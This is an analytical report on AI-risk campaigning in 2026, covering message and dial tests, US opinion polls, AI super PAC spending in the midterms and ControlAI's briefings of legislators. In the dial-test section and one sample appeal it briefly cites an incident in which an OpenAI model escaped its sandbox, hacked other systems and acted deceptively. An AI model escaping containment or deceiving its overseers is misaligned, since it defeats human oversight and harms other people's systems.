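Campaigners can also talk about both kinds of harm, one after the other. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an attempt to do this. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message, so researchers can see which sentences they respond well or badly to. Engagious ran two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

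The script began with current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, loss of privacy and dehumanisation. It then covered emerging problems, followed by future ones in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or seize control, or AI itself becomes a threat. It ended with six policies. The Department of Energy would test AI systems, companies would report incidents and install a "kill switch", the United States would tighten export controls on chips, states could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would get more say over data centres.

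In its July script, Engagious cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox (a closed test environment), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that it made future catastrophes seem considerably more plausible to them.

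This fits the self-reference explanation, because an example made an abstract danger easier to imagine. But Engagious changed several things at once. The August script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that it dehumanises them. Before the test began, Engagious expected current problems to work best first. Every group heard the problems in the same order, so the test couldn't show whether opening with catastrophe would have done worse. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and the document names no sponsor.

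Another survey tested whether Americans agree with what public figures say about AI. Toscano and Stone (2026) showed almost 6,200 people five quotations in random order, without the speakers' names (*How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Institute for Family Studies).

| Speaker | Gist of the quotation | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
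| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and for a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve lives | 38% |
| David Sacks | Cut red tape so that American companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

None of the quotations mentions extinction, so the test can't show how that argument would have done. The results are mildly encouraging for people who prefer to talk about jobs, since Hawley's attack on AI beat all three pro-AI statements. But the Pope's much gentler statement beat Hawley's by 16 points, perhaps because it asks for very little and hardly anyone opposes moral discernment.

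In the same survey, Toscano and Stone also asked when AI companies should face major fines. 70% favoured fines if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% did if an AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. People apparently take loss of control about as seriously as harm to a child when it is a specific event with obvious victims. That suggests extinction does badly in message tests partly because campaigners describe it vaguely, although a power cut is far less serious than extinction.

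The survey report doesn't name a funder. The Future of Life Institute later recommended a $550,000 grant for the Institute for Family Studies' "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project, according to its page *Institute for Family Studies* (2026). The page dates from July 2026, six months after the survey came out, and doesn't mention the survey. The grant means that a group which campaigns against superintelligence now supports an organisation known for its work on families.

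Longer explanations of catastrophic risk may be more persuasive than single sentences. Noah Wilson had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about it, which took three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, and about as many said they were more supportive of federal regulation. A story about gradually losing control scored highest, and an explanation of why AI might pursue harmful goals scored lowest, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The study had no control group, 20 of the readers were Wilson's friends and family, and asking people whether a text changed their mind encourages them to say yes. It still shows that arguments about extinction don't necessarily put off people who spend a few minutes reading them.

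### One appeal in three versions

Suppose a campaign wants Americans to ask their senators for an AI treaty. It could send out any of these appeals:

> **Extinction.** AI companies are trying to build machines far smarter than any person, and nobody knows how to control such machines. Many experts think they could kill us all. Please ask your senator to support a treaty that stops every country from building them.

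> **Jobs.** AI companies want machines that can do your job for less than you earn. Your children may never get a first job. Please ask your senator to support a treaty that stops every country from building more powerful AI.

> **Sequenced.** AI is already threatening jobs and harming children. This year an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked others. Companies now want to build far smarter machines, and if they lose control of them, we could all die. Please ask your senator to support a treaty that stops every country from building them.

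Going by the message test, fewer people will like the extinction argument, though younger adults may mind it less. People who are convinced by it have little reason to settle for less than a treaty, because retraining programmes and taxes would not prevent extinction. Some readers will think extinction is possible but too unlikely to justify a ban, and they may accept safety tests instead.

More people will agree with the start of the jobs version, but its last sentence asks for a treaty, which is an odd answer to unemployment. A senator could reply to every letter by promising to vote for retraining, and many of the people who wrote would be satisfied. The likely result is wide agreement followed by support for job programmes, taxes on AI companies or restrictions on layoffs.

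The sequenced version should keep most of that audience for its first two sentences and lose some at the third. The Engagious groups suggest that those who stay will back tests, incident reports and a kill switch, and some may also support a treaty. A few conservative men in those groups worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and Engagious reports that most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Their reason was fairness between rivals, which none of the three appeals mentions.

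To compare the extinction and jobs versions of its argument, a campaign needs to know what share of readers accept each version and what share of those readers then support a treaty. In an invented example, the extinction version convinces 30% of readers and 60% of those support a treaty, which gives 18% of all readers (30% × 60%). If the jobs version convinces 60% of readers, only 30% of them need to support a treaty to match that result. The message tests give some indication of the first share but almost none of the second.

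To measure both, researchers could send each version to a random group, offer everyone the same choice of laws, including a treaty, and count the letters people send. A fourth group that received nothing would show how many letters would have come anyway.

### Does support won on jobs carry over to a treaty?

Trippenbach and colleagues believe that anger about nearer harms can at least build support for stronger regulation. They point to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy gradually merged into one agenda. Similarly, anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Once a government has inspectors who can test a chatbot for one danger, it can ask them to test for others.

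The paper doesn't claim this will happen by itself. Politicians might settle for an age limit on chatbots, and companies might dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic. It recommends that campaigners present each scandal as evidence of a wider problem and keep asking for more after the first law passes.

Travis M., in *Study Report*, asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 AI issues, including job losses, deepfakes and superintelligence. People who worried more about one tended to worry more about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. Someone anxious about jobs is therefore probably more open than average to a campaign's other arguments. But this doesn't show that raising one worry raises the rest, since some people may just choose high numbers for everything. A correlation of 0.48 also leaves more than three quarters of the variation in one worry unexplained by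 another.

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, discussed earlier, headlines about extinction slightly raised concern about present harms. Campaigners who start with jobs need concern about jobs to raise concern about extinction, and to increase support for particular laws.

The remedies people choose for job losses have little to do with a treaty. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 54% of Americans wanted the government to put creating good jobs first, 17% preferred direct income support and 15% wanted no intervention. Asked how to pay for protecting workers, 49% chose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI. Blue Rose didn't offer the option of slowing AI down, which some respondents might have preferred. But a poll by the magazine The Argument found that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, with software engineering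 and manufacturing as the exceptions.

Blue Rose also tested more than 1,000 campaign videos in survey experiments between January 2025 and March 2026. Videos that attacked the rich over AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on any other topic. One promised workers a new job, health care and protected housing, all paid for by companies and billionaires. This is good evidence that economic fear of AI moves votes, but towards one party. The US Senate needs a two-thirds majority to approve a treaty, so a campaign that makes AI a Democratic issue could win elections without getting enough Senate votes for a treaty.

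Some popular laws could make a treaty harder to reach. The Engagious groups supported six policies, including tighter export controls on chips, and conservatives worried more than liberals that China would use chips against the United States. Export controls are meant to hold China back, but MIRI's draft would need its cooperation, with Chinese inspectors working alongside American ones. A government could pursue both policies, but voters who learned to fear Chinese AI might not trust China to keep an agreement.

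The draft would also disappoint many people who care mainly about work, because it would leave existing models in use. A translator who has already lost clients to a chatbot wouldn't get them back. The draft would protect her only from future systems, so she might reasonably prefer a law that taxes current ones.

Job loss doesn't seem to be the main reason people support a slowdown. When JUST Capital asked Americans who favour a pause which concern they most wanted addressed, 21% chose data privacy and security, 20% chose AI safety, including loss of control, and 16% chose accuracy. Job loss was not among the top three. Respondents were asked what a pause should fix, not what had persuaded them to support one, but the high ranking of AI safety is some reason to keep loss of control in the argument.

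The first round of Engagious tests is probably the clearest evidence on carry-over. Participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, so a campaign for those policies can leave out extinction and lose little support. But for the same reason, support for a kill switch or incident reports doesn't show how many people would accept a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be right that people won't demand a ban on superintelligence without hearing why anyone would want one. The message tests give campaigners a reason to explain this after raising something more familiar, preferably with a real incident in between.

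## How broad public support is and how much it counts in elections

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI, according to polls with very different sponsors. The share who want a ban ranges from about a fifth to about two thirds, depending largely on what other options the poll offers. It is harder to find out whether many of them would change their vote over the issue, and this was still unclear after the November 2026 midterm elections.

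### The polls of 2026

The best polls to start with come from organisations that have no policy to promote. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI and 8% think it has done too much. YouGov (2026) found that 48% wanted AI much more regulated and another 27% somewhat more. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

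Other polls come from organisations with a stake in the results. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 82% of likely voters agree that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. The Institute says in *New Polling* that it exists to teach people about the "urgent need for public oversight" of AI, and that a sister group builds support for policies. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) covers a survey by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, taken around the time Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI.

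Two commercial pollsters asked narrower questions. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey that the company funded itself. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz describes a poll by his firm, Change Research, in which voters had to weigh stricter rules against the American lead in AI.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | What people answered | Result |
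|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 Feb–20 March | 1,330 adult citizens | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April | 1,099 adult citizens | Should AI be much more regulated, somewhat more, and so on? | 75% more |
| Change Research | 3–7 April | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead? | Majority yes |
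| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | Agree or disagree: no smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | 82% agree |
| Verasight | 18–19 June | 1,690 adults | Support or oppose making companies publish safety-test results | 89% support |
| Data for Progress | Published 10 Sept | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose the Sanders and Casar bill | 68% support |
| AP-NORC | September | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast |

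The samples differ in quality as well as size. Annenberg and AP-NORC recruit people at random, while the AI Policy Institute used online panels that anyone can join. Some members of such panels answer carelessly just to get paid. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey of an opt-in sample, 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The Institute gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks, which should reduce the effect of careless answers somewhat.

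These polls are a poor guide to whether concern rose during the year. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In mid-September, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) put the share of voters at half, while AP-NORC's figure from the same month was 64%. Someone could pick two of these figures to show a rise or a fall, but the difference probably comes from the samples and wording, and only the same pollster repeating the same question can show a trend.

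The AI Policy Institute came closest to polling on a treaty when it asked whether the United States should coordinate with its allies on AI standards. 55% were in favour and 26% against, making this the least popular of the fifteen measures that the Institute broke down by party. China is not an ally, so the result is weak evidence of how voters would view the agreement that MIRI has drafted. Change Research found in 2025 that most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development. Those voters might welcome a treaty that binds China or refuse one that binds the United States.

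Britain has less polling on superintelligence. The 60% support for a ban that campaigners quote to politicians comes from a YouGov survey that ControlAI commissioned in January 2025. In the same survey, 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before releasing them. As in the United States, a safety requirement was even more popular than a ban.

### How the question changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The highest figure came from a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation. The lowest came from a plain question about testing the most capable models for risks to national security. The eight questions differed in the policies they described as well as in their wording, so wording doesn't explain the whole range. For example, a voter could want safety standards without wanting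 security agencies to test commercial products.

The Institute's questions about a ban allow a cleaner comparison because they described essentially the same policy both times, a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, compared with 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards.

A campaigner could fairly object that the second pairing described standards that would prevent AI from evading human control, a remedy that MIRI doesn't believe exists. The ban also covered every system more powerful than today's, so it was closer to a pause than to a ban on superintelligence alone. But legislators usually have a moderate option to consider, and its supporters will describe it as a solution, so the 21% is a better guide than the 63% to how a ban would do in that debate.

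Polls on data centres vary just as much. Gallup found in the spring that 70% of Americans opposed building them in their communities, according to the Miami Herald. Annenberg found 49% opposed and 30% neutral. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI rules, and 38% would if the alternative came with safeguards. The Institute also reports that 72% of one party's voters and 76% of the other's "accept" a data centre with safeguards. Those figures seem to come from a choice between two options that both allowed the data centre, so people who wanted none could not say so.

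Agreement bias (or acquiescence) is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Some people do it to be polite, and others because agreeing takes less thought than objecting. In a Pew experiment, far more people agreed that military strength was the best way to ensure peace than chose that statement when diplomacy was the other option. The AI Policy Institute's three most popular results, all above 80%, came from asking people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement, and in each case agreeing meant favouring control of AI.

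A pollster can measure the bias toward agreeing by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement, for example that companies should be free to build AI smarter than humans before they can control it. If 82% agreed with the original and 30% with its opposite, at least 12% of people would agree with whichever statement they were given (82 + 30 − 100 = 12). Annenberg and YouGov found a majority for regulation without using agree-or-disagree statements, so this bias can't explain the whole majority.

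Leaving out a "not sure" option has a similar effect. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported publishing safety tests and 11% opposed it. Those figures total 100%, so people without an opinion had to pick a side or skip the question. In the same survey, 35% chose "not sure" when asked whether the government or the companies should have the final say on safety. If a third of each side had chosen "not sure" on safety tests, support would have been about 59% and opposition about 7%. Supporters would still outnumber opponents eight to one, but the headline figure would be less impressive.

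Hardly anyone has read the bills that polls ask about, so the questions usually include a summary, which tends to describe a bill's purpose and leave out its drawbacks. The summary may also combine several demands. Besides the ban and the pause, the Sanders and Casar bill would tell the government to seek international agreements, according to a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The 68% figure doesn't show which of these provisions people liked. A poll taken the week a bill is announced also can't capture the effect of advertising that opponents would pay for later. In September 2012, about 60% of California voters supported a ballot measure to label genetically modified food. Food and seed companies spent more than $40 million against it, and it lost in November with under 49%.

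More people support regulation than oppose it, even on the poll questions that show the least support. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in late October, over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

### How much voters care

Pollsters usually measure an issue's salience with an open-ended question. For decades, Gallup has asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country without giving them a list, so an issue counts only if people think of it themselves. Requiring people to rank AI against prices, health care and immigration would also work.

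Pollsters more often asked about AI without making voters choose between it and other issues. For example, Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters call it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue than it is now, but people can predict this without caring much about AI themselves.

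What campaign professionals do may be more revealing, since they pay for research on what moves votes. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, reported on election day that the two main AI spending networks had put more than $50 million into nearly 50 races, and that their television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI. The network that favours light regulation had an obvious reason to avoid the subject, but the network that favours safeguards also avoided it despite having a popular position, presumably because other subjects moved more voters.

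That was starting to change by October. Guardrails Alliance, a group that supports regulation, ran advertisements in four states about candidates' positions on AI, and the Democratic group Tomorrow Together attacked Republicans' records on it. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called AI the most important issue of the election and supported a ban on superintelligence. He tied the issue to jobs and the cost of living, an approach supported by the message tests.

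AI probably became a more prominent issue in 2026, at least to politicians, but the part that reached voters was mostly data centres. People object to data centres because of electricity, water, waste and noise, and are satisfied if one moves to the next county. Even Annie Andrews, a Democrat who built much of her Senate campaign in South Carolina around data centres, mentioned them only after lower costs and an end to the war when she told Newsweek what voters wanted.

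### Whether AI is becoming partisan

In a 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, 58% of Americans agreed that AI should be strictly regulated, with little difference between the parties (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). A year later, the AI Policy Institute also found bipartisan agreement. In its poll, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans favoured mandatory standards, and the parties differed by one point on keeping companies from building AI they can't control.

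Annenberg's results look much more partisan, with 77% of Democrats but only 53% of Republicans saying the government had done too little. The most likely reason is that Annenberg asked people to judge the government, which a Republican president leads, while the Institute asked about policies without linking them to any politician. If so, agreement between the parties may last only until voters associate a position on AI with one side.

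Voters don't yet seem to see a strong difference between the parties on AI. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Donald Trump, 24% answered "about the same" on AI regulation, the highest share for any of the eight. But the gap between the parties on that question was 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party is better on AI, although 67% disapprove of how Trump has handled it.

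Party leaders have begun to take different positions on AI. Trump has opposed slowing it down because he fears China would gain. Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A Newsweek scorecard, described in Rouhandeh's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (2026), rated every member of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic). Results were mixed overall, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

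Candidates often crossed party lines. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) lists two Republicans, Mike Rogers (El-Sayed's opponent) and Stacy Garrity (the candidate for governor of Pennsylvania), who wanted to pause new data centres. Several likely Democratic candidates for president avoided endorsing Sanders's pause on AI itself, so his bill has not yet made a pause the Democratic position.

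Opinion on AI regulation could split by party quickly, as opinion on climate change did. In 1997 Gallup found Democrats and Republicans about equally likely to say that global warming had begun. Within about a decade, after the parties' leaders had taken opposite sides, the gap between their voters was more than 30 points. Many voters had apparently taken their view from their party. Sanders's support may help AI campaigns get attention but make it harder for Republicans to agree with them.

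### Money and results in the midterms

Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats this election cycle, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks.

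Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Both networks received money from the AI industry, so calling them the industry side and the safety side is only a convenient shorthand. Neither campaigned for a treaty. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

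| Race | Leading the Future and linked groups | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Over $8.1m against Alex Bores | About $15m for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8m for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Florida 25th district | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,426 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
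| Montana 1st district | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |

The New York primary in June was the most expensive House primary of the cycle. One candidate, Bores, had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future wanted his defeat to deter other politicians. His loss was not clearly a victory for the industry. Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Bores finished behind Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Voters who cared about the issue could therefore have chosen either man. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future and still lost.

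After that, Leading the Future grew cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes this change to a backlash from both parties. The group spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The South Carolina race was the industry's biggest bet on a competitive seat in November. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that usually elects Republicans. Public First called the national results a "crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited voters' anger over data centres with helping Democrats win.

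That may be true in places, but the results can't show it. Democrats took control of Congress in a year when voters were also angry about prices and a war, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. In Florida, where the networks backed opposing candidates, Leading the Future's candidate, a Democrat, won. In Nebraska, Public First helped re-elect Ricketts, whose main worry about AI is losing the race to China. A candidate's party would have predicted most of these results better than the AI network funding them.

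Graham lost by 4.4 points, so AI would have decided the race if about 2.2 voters in every 100 switched from her to Andrews because of it. That could have happened. But Graham had held the seat only since July, when she replaced her late brother, and nobody knows how she would have done without the data centres. A researcher could compare the swing in South Carolina with that in similar states where AI hardly came up, but local differences between candidates could easily account for two points.

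Spending by the AI networks probably changed few votes directly. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as mail, phone calls and doorstep visits. Their best estimate was that contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. It sometimes worked in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. That gave the networks good reason to spend early, as they mostly did.

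A committee's record of wins does not measure its influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examined Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that boasted of winning 86 of the 93 races in which it spent money. By her count, it won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. An AI committee that spends mostly in safe seats can produce an equally good record without changing any election results.

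Voters gave a more direct answer on data centres, with no candidate's character or party to judge. On the same day in November, Stan reports, they rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The 41 places weren't typical, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, but the result will impress politicians. It shows that people will vote against something AI companies want when they can see it from their homes, an advantage that a ban on superintelligence doesn't have.

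The money may influence legislators more than voters. White argues that much of the crypto committees' power in Congress comes from fear of what they might spend, and that their losses have weakened it. Similarly, a state legislator who watched $8.1 million go into attacks on Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, whether or not the attacks made him lose the primary. After November, the legislator would also know that the industry's largest bet had failed, and that its money had given the other candidate a nickname to use.

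## Briefing legislators directly

Campaigners can teach a legislator about superintelligence in a meeting of less than an hour, without buying advertisements and regardless of what voters think. ControlAI has built its campaign around such meetings. It began contacting British parliamentarians in late 2024 and asks each one it meets to sign a short campaign statement. It has since used the same method in Canada, Germany and the United States.

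### From a cold email to a signature

Much of what outsiders know about the method comes from *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI. She first looked for parliamentarians who had already shown an interest in AI, but this was slow, so ControlAI also wrote to people it had no connection with. More accepted than she expected. She kept writing to those who didn't answer, since a busy office tends to reply to whatever is at the top of the inbox. She reports that nobody got angry and some thanked her.

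A briefing takes about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. They open by handing over the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and the list of people who signed it. If they opened by simply claiming that AI could kill everyone, they would be strangers from a campaign group who had to prove it on the spot. The signatories include Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run leading AI companies, and scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Some parliamentarians are surprised to see Bill Gates on the list. The staff can then explain why these people were worried. They say that engineers grow AI rather than build it and don't understand how the result works, and that makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft have to prove their products are safe before they are used.

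García Martínez wants a pitch simple enough for parliamentarians to repeat, because constituents and colleagues will ask them why they signed. She keeps about 80% of it fixed and experiments with the rest, preferably in meetings with staff, who are franker than the parliamentarians they work for. She also brings newspaper articles and the YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned as evidence that the public cares.

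Some parliamentarians suspect that technology executives are exaggerating the danger of AI to attract investors. García Martínez replies that Hinton left Google to speak about the danger and that some employees were willing to give up shares worth millions. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project that was too risky, so García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm.

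The list of names is effective partly because it leaves out the researchers who declined to sign or who think the risk is tiny. A parliamentarian with 45 minutes to spare won't hear from them. The 2023 statement also asked only that reducing the risk be a global priority, so Altman could sign it and go on trying to build superintelligence, which ControlAI wants to prohibit.

At the end of the meeting, the advisers ask the parliamentarian to sign ControlAI's own statement and to suggest a colleague who might be interested. García Martínez pays more attention to signatures and introductions than to compliments, because parliamentarians are too polite to call a briefing a waste of time. At the start, people told ControlAI that no lawmaker would sign such a strongly worded statement.

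ControlAI then publishes the names and uses them in the next meetings. Miotti thinks each supporter makes further meetings and signatures slightly easier to get, at home and abroad. His staff started in Britain with no names, but in Canada, Germany and the United States they could begin by saying that dozens of British lawmakers from different parties already considered superintelligence a threat to national security.

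### The record since 2024

*More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025) reports that the number of British supporters passed 100 in the second week of December 2025. The most detailed count, in a post by lgonza and a co-author titled *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, puts the number of signatories at 125 by 5 May 2026. Of the 125, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The international totals in the table come from a March post by ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti (2026), and from the group's home page as of August.

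| Date | British signatories | Briefings |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | About a third of those briefed | Over 70 British parliamentarians |
| Mid-December 2025 | Over 100 | – |
| March 2026 | Over 110 (by January) | 279 lawmakers in all countries, plus over 90 US congressional offices |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | Over 160 meetings in Britain |
| August 2026 | Over 125 | Over 400 lawmakers in four countries |

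ControlAI won its first hundred signatures in about a year, or roughly eight a month. The next 25 took almost five months, or five a month, and the published total barely moved over the summer. If each signature made the next much easier to get, the pace should have picked up. Perhaps ControlAI had already reached most of those willing to sign, or its small team had turned to other work. For example, it drew up a bill against superintelligence for the Labour MP Alex Sobel, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI may also have lost some signatories in the Scottish and Welsh parliamentary elections on 7 May, two days after the count of 125.

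### How many of the people it meets sign

ControlAI's success rate in Britain could be 78%, 48.5% or 7%, depending on what one divides by.

The highest figure is the number of signatures per meeting (125 ÷ 160 ≈ 78%). It overstates the meetings' effect, because some people signed by email or before their briefing. ControlAI excludes those people from its conversion rate, along with anyone who already supported the campaign, and gets 48.5%. If all 160 meetings were with different, unconvinced parliamentarians, that rate would produce about 78 signatures (160 × 0.485), so about 47 of the 125 must have come in another way. ControlAI attributes only five to ten signatures to constituents' emails. The rest of the 47 may have come from people who answered ControlAI's own emails or heard about the campaign from colleagues, which would mean that asking for a signature can win many supporters without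 a briefing.

The rate has also risen since May 2025, when one in three people signed. By the time of García Martínez's follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she had doubled her number of meetings and the overall rate had reached 48.5%. About 60% of those in the later meetings must therefore have signed, unless people from the early meetings signed months afterwards. That fits Miotti's view that existing signatories attract new ones, although García Martínez had also had a year to improve the pitch.

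The lowest figure is the share of all seats. About 46 MPs have signed, or 7% of the Commons, and a similar number of peers, or about 6% of the Lords. The 32 devolved signatories held about 11% of the seats in their legislatures. lgonza puts the share of all parliamentarians at 8.9%, but that seems to divide all 125 signatories by the 1,400 or so members at Westminster, where only 93 of them sit. If the total also includes the members of the devolved legislatures, the share is about 7%.

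It is hard to predict what more briefings would achieve, mainly because legislators choose whether to attend. ControlAI began by writing to every British lawmaker, and roughly one in ten has had a meeting. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 legislators already distrust AI companies enough to sign. If 60 of them accept a meeting, along with 60 of the other 900, and only the distrustful ones sign, the campaign will report a conversion rate of 50% without having changed anyone's mind. Those signatures would still be useful, because they turn private worry into public support. But if the campaign briefed the remaining 880 legislators, it would gain at most 40 more signatures.

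The real briefings probably do more than that. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks, so few can have had a settled view on superintelligence beforehand. But people who know little about AI can still be quick to believe the worst of technology companies.

This affects how far the method can grow. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that ControlAI could secure an international prohibition if it expanded enough, and they think that sum would give it a real chance within a few years. Miotti expects new staff to do at least as well as the first ones, because the method relies on a tested routine instead of political contacts. That is plausible in a country where nobody has tried it, but in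 Britain new staff would mostly be writing to people who have ignored ControlAI's emails for up to two years.

### Canada, Germany and the United States

Canada is the best evidence that the method works elsewhere. According to lgonza, one staff member met 100 lawmakers there in about nine months, and parliamentary committees held hearings on the subject. By August, ControlAI had over 30 Canadian supporters. If all of them sit in the federal Parliament, which has 448 members, they make up about 7% of it, about the same share as at Westminster. The statement they agreed to also goes further than the British one by calling for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence.

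The German campaign is at an earlier stage. Miotti reported in March that the one staff member in Germany and the one in Canada had together increased the number of lawmakers they had briefed from about 50 to over 100 in two months. The German campaign page listed Matthias David Mieves, a member of the Bundestag, as a supporter. In April 2026, ControlAI's German statement still said that "Canada should negotiate" the ban, and the page invited members of the House of Lords to sign, evidently because ControlAI had adapted the page from the other countries' versions in a hurry.

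In the United States, ControlAI used the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff to meet 18 members of Congress, about 3% of the total, and aides from more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. It reports over 100 American briefings since mid-2025 but gives no number of supporters comparable to the 125 in Britain, so the American conversion rate is unknown. It has also kept its American request narrow by not supporting a moratorium on data centres. Opposition to data centres was the most popular AI cause of the midterms, but ControlAI says a moratorium would not deal with extinction risk.

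### Comparison with other British campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and their co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Neither writer is independent of ControlAI, since both belong to the Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also commented on a draft of the post, which recommends giving ControlAI more money. The writers disclose the connection and publish most of the numbers behind their conclusions, so readers can redo the sums.

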